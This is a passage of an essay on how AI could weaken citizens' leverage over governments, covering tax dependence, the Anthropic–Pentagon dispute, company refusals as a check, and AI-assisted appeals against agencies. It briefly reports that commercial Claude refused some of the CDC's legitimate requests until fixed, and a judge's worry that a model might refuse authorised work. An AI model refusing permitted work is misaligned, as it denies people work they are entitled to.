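People could keep some power even if nobody needed their work. Most pensioners in rich democracies no longer work, and many receive more from the state than they pay in tax. Governments are still wary of cutting pensions, because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections could continue while politicians left more and more decisions to AI and faced fewer consequences for ignoring voters. Pensioners are also only a partial precedent, because they live among workers who expect to need pensions themselves, and no country has yet had nearly all its adults living on state support without working.

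Property could help too, since someone with shares in AI companies would have an income without a job. But many people own few shares or none, and ownership is only as secure as the courts and police that protect it. Even wealthy owners can lose influence when the economy changes. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge about English landowners, who began the industrial revolution rich and well connected but lost power to entrepreneurs.

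People's ability to use force can matter even when their government's money does not come from them. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's ruler spent more on ordinary people because he faced a serious threat of revolt.

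Drago and Laine doubt that this protection would last, because AI could help a government spot rebels early and fight them with cheap drones. That would depend on how good the systems were and whether they obeyed. If they did obey, a ruler would stop needing the people at about the time they lost the means to threaten him.

### Taxing AI and sharing the money

A government could also tax income from AI and share it out. Norway has put its oil money into a fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and it remains one of the world's most democratic countries. But it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. *The Intelligence Curse* contrasts Norway mainly with the Congo, and a reader objected on the forum LessWrong that the two countries differ in too many other ways to show that good institutions made the difference.

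Kulveit and colleagues support taxing AI income but expect it to serve mostly as a stopgap. Citizens can threaten to withhold the taxes a government lives on, but if they live on payments from the government instead, it can threaten to cut them off. Kulveit and colleagues also fear that countries that hold AI back will lose ground to those that don't.

How much this matters depends on who controls the payments. In Babylon, debtors could not count on relief because the king decided when to grant it. People would be in much the same position if a president could cancel their monthly payments. They would be more secure if they owned shares, or if only a broad vote could change the payments, at least while courts still restrained the government.

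### Jobs and tax records

This matters most if AI replaces nearly all human work, which may happen slowly or never. Automating manual work requires capable robots as well as software, and many parents will want a human to teach their children. Drago and Laine reply that parents without jobs could not pay for the teacher, and that a government with no need for educated workers might not pay either.

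The early evidence on jobs is mixed. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported from American payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, using Danish records, found that chatbots had almost no effect on average pay or hours. Both studies cover AI much weaker than today's, so they are a poor guide to the effects of current systems.

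Even rising wages would not prove that people's bargaining power was safe. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow while AI does only some tasks, because it makes people more productive at the rest. Wages then collapse before AI can do everything, because too many people compete for the few tasks that remain.

Tax records could give an earlier warning. Suppose a government collects $85 billion from wages and $15 billion from company profits. If a tenth of its workers stop working for a year, it loses about $8.5 billion, or 8.5% of its revenue. Later, AI companies pay $180 billion in taxes and wages bring in only $20 billion. The same strike would now cost the government $2 billion, or 1%. Its revenue has doubled, but its workers have lost most of their leverage over it.

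The useful measure is therefore the share of revenue that comes from people's work, not total revenue. Most governments are still far from the second case. In the United States in 2024, individual income taxes brought in about half of federal revenue, payroll taxes about a third, and corporate income tax about a tenth. Drago and Laine put the average corporate tax share across rich countries at 11.5% in 2022, and suggest comparing it with oil's share in Norway (about 30%) and Saudi Arabia (75%).

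The usual tax categories could hide a change, though. Someone who makes a fortune selling shares in an AI company pays individual income tax on it, so that tax would be counted with the tax on nurses' wages. Sales taxes can also mislead, because when people without jobs spend their state benefits in shops, the tax they pay comes from money the government gave them.

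## Who controls AI: governments, companies or citizens

A government that depended on taxes from AI companies would need those companies more than it needed its workers. The first rulers who used writing did not rely on outside suppliers, because their own officials had developed it. Private companies built modern AI and offered it to the public and to governments at about the same time. Power could therefore pass to the companies instead of the state, or citizens could use AI to defend themselves against both.

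### Using AI and controlling it

| | Early writing in Mesopotamia | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who developed it | Temple and palace officials | Private companies |
| How fast it spread | Private archives common after about 1,300 years | More than a billion users within about four years |
| What a user needs | Clay, a reed and years of training | An internet connection |
| Who can cut a user off | Hardly anyone | The company that runs the model |

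The last row matters most, because a billion people can use AI without controlling the models, the data or the computing power. Once a merchant had learned to write, nobody could take the skill away or read his tablets from a distance. A chatbot user, however, sends every question to a company's computers. The company keeps the conversations, and it can change the model, refuse certain requests or close the account. From May to September 2025, an American court order required OpenAI to keep even chats that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright lawsuit.

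Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can download and run it. The best of these open-weight models trail the leading ones by months. Running one is somewhat like knowing how to write, because its maker cannot alter or withdraw a copy that somebody already has. But a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, as much as sixty ordinary laptops combined. Smaller models run on one laptop but can do less. Very few organisations can afford to train a leading model from scratch, so if the companies that publish weights stopped doing so, everyone else would fall further behind.

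Open weights help rulers too. A government that every AI company had turned away could run an open-weight model and retrain it to obey orders it would otherwise refuse. A delay of a few months would not protect people much, because police who want to search a million messages may not need the best model.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Private ownership means someone outside the government can say no. The clearest test so far is a dispute between Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

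American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would kill without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see directly how the department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

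In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people unsupervised, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later noted that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

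Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business.

Courts have ruled differently on the US government's actions against Anthropic. On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled in California that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticising the government's views on AI, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever supplier it liked. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government in a separate case about Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can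 label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not let the government blacklist a contractor for enforcing restrictions it had been honest about (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work, while Lin's ruling against the wider measures stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

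The judges were partly worried about different things. By August, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already running on military systems. But a company that can't alter an installed model can still train the next version differently. A model can also refuse work that its maker never meant to block. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Katsas's concern about dependence is therefore reasonable in general, though Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything.

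### How much one company's refusal can do

Anthropic's refusal inconvenienced the Pentagon but did not stop it from getting AI. In February an official admitted that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rival models were "just behind" for specialised government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). OpenAI soon made its own agreement with the Pentagon. It claimed its safeguards were stronger than Anthropic's, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*.

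On 1 May, nine weeks after Trump's order, the War Department announced a much larger set of deals. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies that will supply its classified networks for "lawful operational use". They include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Reflection, which the German broadcaster DW describes as a startup making open-source AI.

Something similar had happened to Microsoft the year before. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing a huge collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's computers in the Netherlands. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some services to a unit in Israel's defence ministry. By then the unit appeared to have moved the calls elsewhere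 and reportedly planned to use Amazon, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, which quotes the Guardian.

Companies are a weaker check on government than officials are. An order that must pass through 20 officials fails if one of them blocks it, but a government that wants AI needs only one willing supplier. If five companies could do the job and each independently had an even chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about 3% of the time. Real companies' decisions are not independent, because they watch each other. A well-publicised refusal might encourage others to refuse, but they might also learn from it that there is a contract to win.

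Some people think companies should not have this power, because people who answer to voters should set the terms of war. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at AFPI, a policy group that backed the government in the Washington case, argues that a company may decline the government's business but should not build its product into military systems and then keep a private veto over lawful operations.

Thayer is right that nobody elected Anthropic. But a term in a contract the government signed gives the company little veto power, especially when the company can't see whether the government complies. The word "lawful" is also largely left to the government's own lawyers to interpret, at least until a court rules. Legislators could settle the matter better than either side by deciding which military and surveillance uses of AI to forbid. Until they do, a company's terms may be the only limit in some areas, and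 the company can drop them whenever it likes.

### Could power move to the companies?

The dispute also shows how much the government wanted Anthropic's technology. Lin found that the department kept negotiating with the company immediately after the ban, and that in August the government was still discussing work with Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. If one company had a model far ahead of the others, the government would have little choice but to accept its terms or seize it.

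A company could gain influence more quietly by becoming hard to replace. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier on Security), Schneier and Sanders are comfortable with independent judges choosing their own AI tools, but they worry about a large technology company running one dominant product that most courts use. Judges have different prejudices, some of which cancel out. If they all relied on one model to explain what a law means, a slight bias in that model would affect every court in the same direction, and the company might not know.

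Companies have governed before. The East India Company collected the taxes of Bengal from 1765 and later commanded an army of roughly 200,000 men. The British government took over its territories in 1858. AI companies have no soldiers or tax collectors, and Hegseth's threats show how much a state can do to a firm on its own soil. The US government seems to have more power than the AI companies as long as several of them compete for its business. That could change if one company pulled far ahead of the others, or if AI did so much of the state's work that officials could no longer manage without the supplier.

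### Making government easier to scrutinise

Citizens may get more out of AI by using it to understand and challenge what governments do. Caputo makes the fullest case for this in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026). He reverses Scott's idea of legibility, using "scrutability" to mean how well people can understand their government.

Caputo's argument starts with American railways, which by the 1880s had become too complicated for courts and legislatures to regulate. Congress therefore created a commission of experts in 1887. The experts could understand railway rates, but judges, politicians and the public then struggled to check the experts. Caputo calls this the "capability-accountability trap". A government needs expertise to deal with complicated problems, but that expertise makes its decisions harder for others to judge.

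American courts responded by checking procedure. A judge who can't assess a model of air pollution can still ask whether the agency kept a record, gave reasons and answered objections. Caputo describes three successive settlements of this kind, following the railways, the Great Depression and the growth of scientific regulation after 1946. Each added requirements, until the procedure became hard to follow. A recent revision that changed one number, the limit on fine particles in the air, took three years, drew 700,000 public comments and came with a 200-page explanation.

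The Supreme Court has recently tried to restore accountability by moving decisions to people the public can identify. In June 2026, for example, it ended the protection that kept presidents from freely dismissing the heads of independent agencies. Voters now know whom to blame, but technical rules, such as those on air quality, are still as hard to read. Caputo's proposed fourth settlement would keep the experts and use AI to make their work easier to understand.

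Suppose a woman applies for disability benefits and receives a form letter that cites three regulations and denies her claim. An AI system with access to her file could explain that the agency thinks she can do a desk job, that her medical records don't mention how long she can sit, and that she has 60 days to appeal. She could then ask her doctor for the missing evidence. Caputo would also use AI to explain proposed rules, help people write useful comments on them, sort the comments by subject, and let members of Congress ask questions about an agency's records in plain language.

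Caputo expects AI to help most with routine decisions like this one, in which an official matches facts to fixed criteria. AI could also help people understand the science behind a technical rule, but it can't remove uncertainty in the science itself. When a decision depends on values, such as how much privacy to give up for security, Caputo would have AI lay out the choices and leave the decision to people.

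The agencies' own AI would need checking too. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a file on each important system, covering its purpose, test results and changes, and who is responsible for it. If an update changed how the system applied a rule, the agency would have to follow a procedure similar to the one for changing the rule itself. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly.

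Caputo also sees an advantage in giving many decisions to one system. When a court corrects one of a thousand officials, the other 999 may carry on as before, but a correction to a shared system reaches every case. A mistake in a shared system also reaches every case, and under Robodebt one affected hundreds of thousands of Australians. A shared system is therefore better only if somebody finds its errors quickly and has the power to make the agency fix them.

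### Does AI help people who complain or appeal?

Caputo's article is a proposal, and there is little direct evidence about people using AI against government agencies. The closest evidence concerns complaints about companies. Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim ran an AI detector over more than 820,000 complaints that Americans had sent to a federal regulator about banks and other financial firms. Complaints that people had probably written with AI were more likely to win some relief. People who use AI may be better at complaining even without it, and detectors make mistakes, but Shin and Kim also found in experiments that AI made complaints more persuasive.

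Patients could appeal more often when insurers refuse to approve treatment. Medicare Advantage, an American public health programme, pays private insurers to cover older people. The research group KFF found that patients appealed only about 12% of its insurers' refusals in 2023, and that about 82% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. At those rates, 1,000 refusals lead to 120 appeals, of which about 98 succeed. People with strong cases are probably the most likely to appeal, so further appeals would succeed less often. But if AI helped another 180 people to appeal and only half of them won, 90 more patients would get some or all of their treatment.

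People who get bad legal advice from AI could lose their cases. In 2024 DoNotPay, a company that had advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 to settle a complaint by American regulators, who said it had never tested whether its product worked as well as a human lawyer. AI can also lead people to request official records that don't exist. In late 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross warned that chatbots were inventing references to documents in archives. Current models are much better at legal work and at checking sources, so AI can probably do more for a claimant now than these cases suggest.

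### The agency still decides

A more lasting problem is that the agency holds the file, writes the rules and often decides the first appeal. It can also use AI itself. Schneier and Sanders describe a Medicare programme that pays companies to use AI to reject requests for treatment they judge wasteful. A patient could use a chatbot to appeal a refusal, but the company would have better access to the data and a financial reason to say no.

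By making appeals easier to file, AI could also overwhelm an agency. If the agency can handle 200 appeals a month and AI raises the number from 200 to 600, the backlog grows by 400 every month. The agency could use AI to clear the backlog, or it could shorten deadlines, charge fees or stop reading carefully. Its choice would probably depend on whether a court or legislature required it to give each person a proper answer.

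Caputo recognises several of these dangers. An agency could design its explanations to make its proposals look good. Companies could flood it with comments from people who don't exist, and rich groups could pay for better AI than everyone else has. Caputo answers that rich groups already have expert lawyers, so ordinary people might gain more from the same technology. This is convincing for a benefits appeal, where the claimant goes from having no help to having some, but less convincing for a fight over a major regulation, where a company can spend millions of dollars on AI and still hire the lawyers.

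AI can improve a citizen's argument much more easily than it can make an official accept it. Athenians could use public accounts against officials because a court of citizens had the power to punish them. Someone who used AI to find an error in the police files of Xinjiang would have had no comparable institution to take it to.

### Less time to adapt

Societies had centuries to develop contracts, witnesses, audits and courts that made written records safer for the people they described. Even modern governments have taken decades to adapt to new technology. American railways grew from 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 166,000 in 1890, but Congress did not create a railway commission until 1887. Ten years later, the Supreme Court ruled that the commission had no power to set rates. Congress restored that power in 1906, and Caputo dates the whole regulatory settlement to 1897–1920.

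AI reached a billion people in less time than Congress took to respond to that ruling. Seven months passed between Trump's order against Anthropic and the appeals court's decision, longer than AI companies now take to replace their leading models. If courts and legislatures take years to set limits, officials and companies will by then have built their systems around whatever they were free to do.

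Fast change doesn't always favour rulers, though. Mesopotamian palaces had a long head start over their subjects with writing, but today's officials have had almost none with chatbots. Many countries also have courts, newspapers and privacy laws, which Uruk lacked. Courts and newspapers can use AI too, and a judge or reporter who can search a million pages in an afternoon may keep up better than the railway commissioners did.

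### Nowhere to go

Flight was one of the few defences people had against early states. A worker who left Umma could hope to reach a place where nobody had his name on a list. That is much harder now, and was becoming so before modern AI. Since 2003, European countries have shared a database of asylum seekers' fingerprints. If a man gives his fingerprints in Greece and later applies for asylum in Germany, German officials can find the match and may try to send him back. AI can make hiding harder still by recognising the face or voice of someone who has changed their name and carries no papers.

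Borders still limit a government's use of force against people abroad, even when it knows a lot about them. Chinese police may have a thick file on a dissident in Canada, but they can't lawfully arrest anyone there. Even so, Freedom House, an American group that monitors political rights, counted 1,219 cases between 2014 and 2024 in which governments physically attacked, detained or otherwise used force against people who had gone abroad. Exiles also usually have relatives at home whom officials can threaten, as Egyptian officials seem to have done nearly four thousand years ago.

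People can stay out of the records without leaving, but it makes ordinary life difficult. Someone with no phone, bank account or identity card is hard to trace, but will struggle to find a legal job, rent a home or claim a benefit. The women on the barley lists at Umma had a similar reason to stay on them, but if they ran, officials could not use the list to trace them very far.
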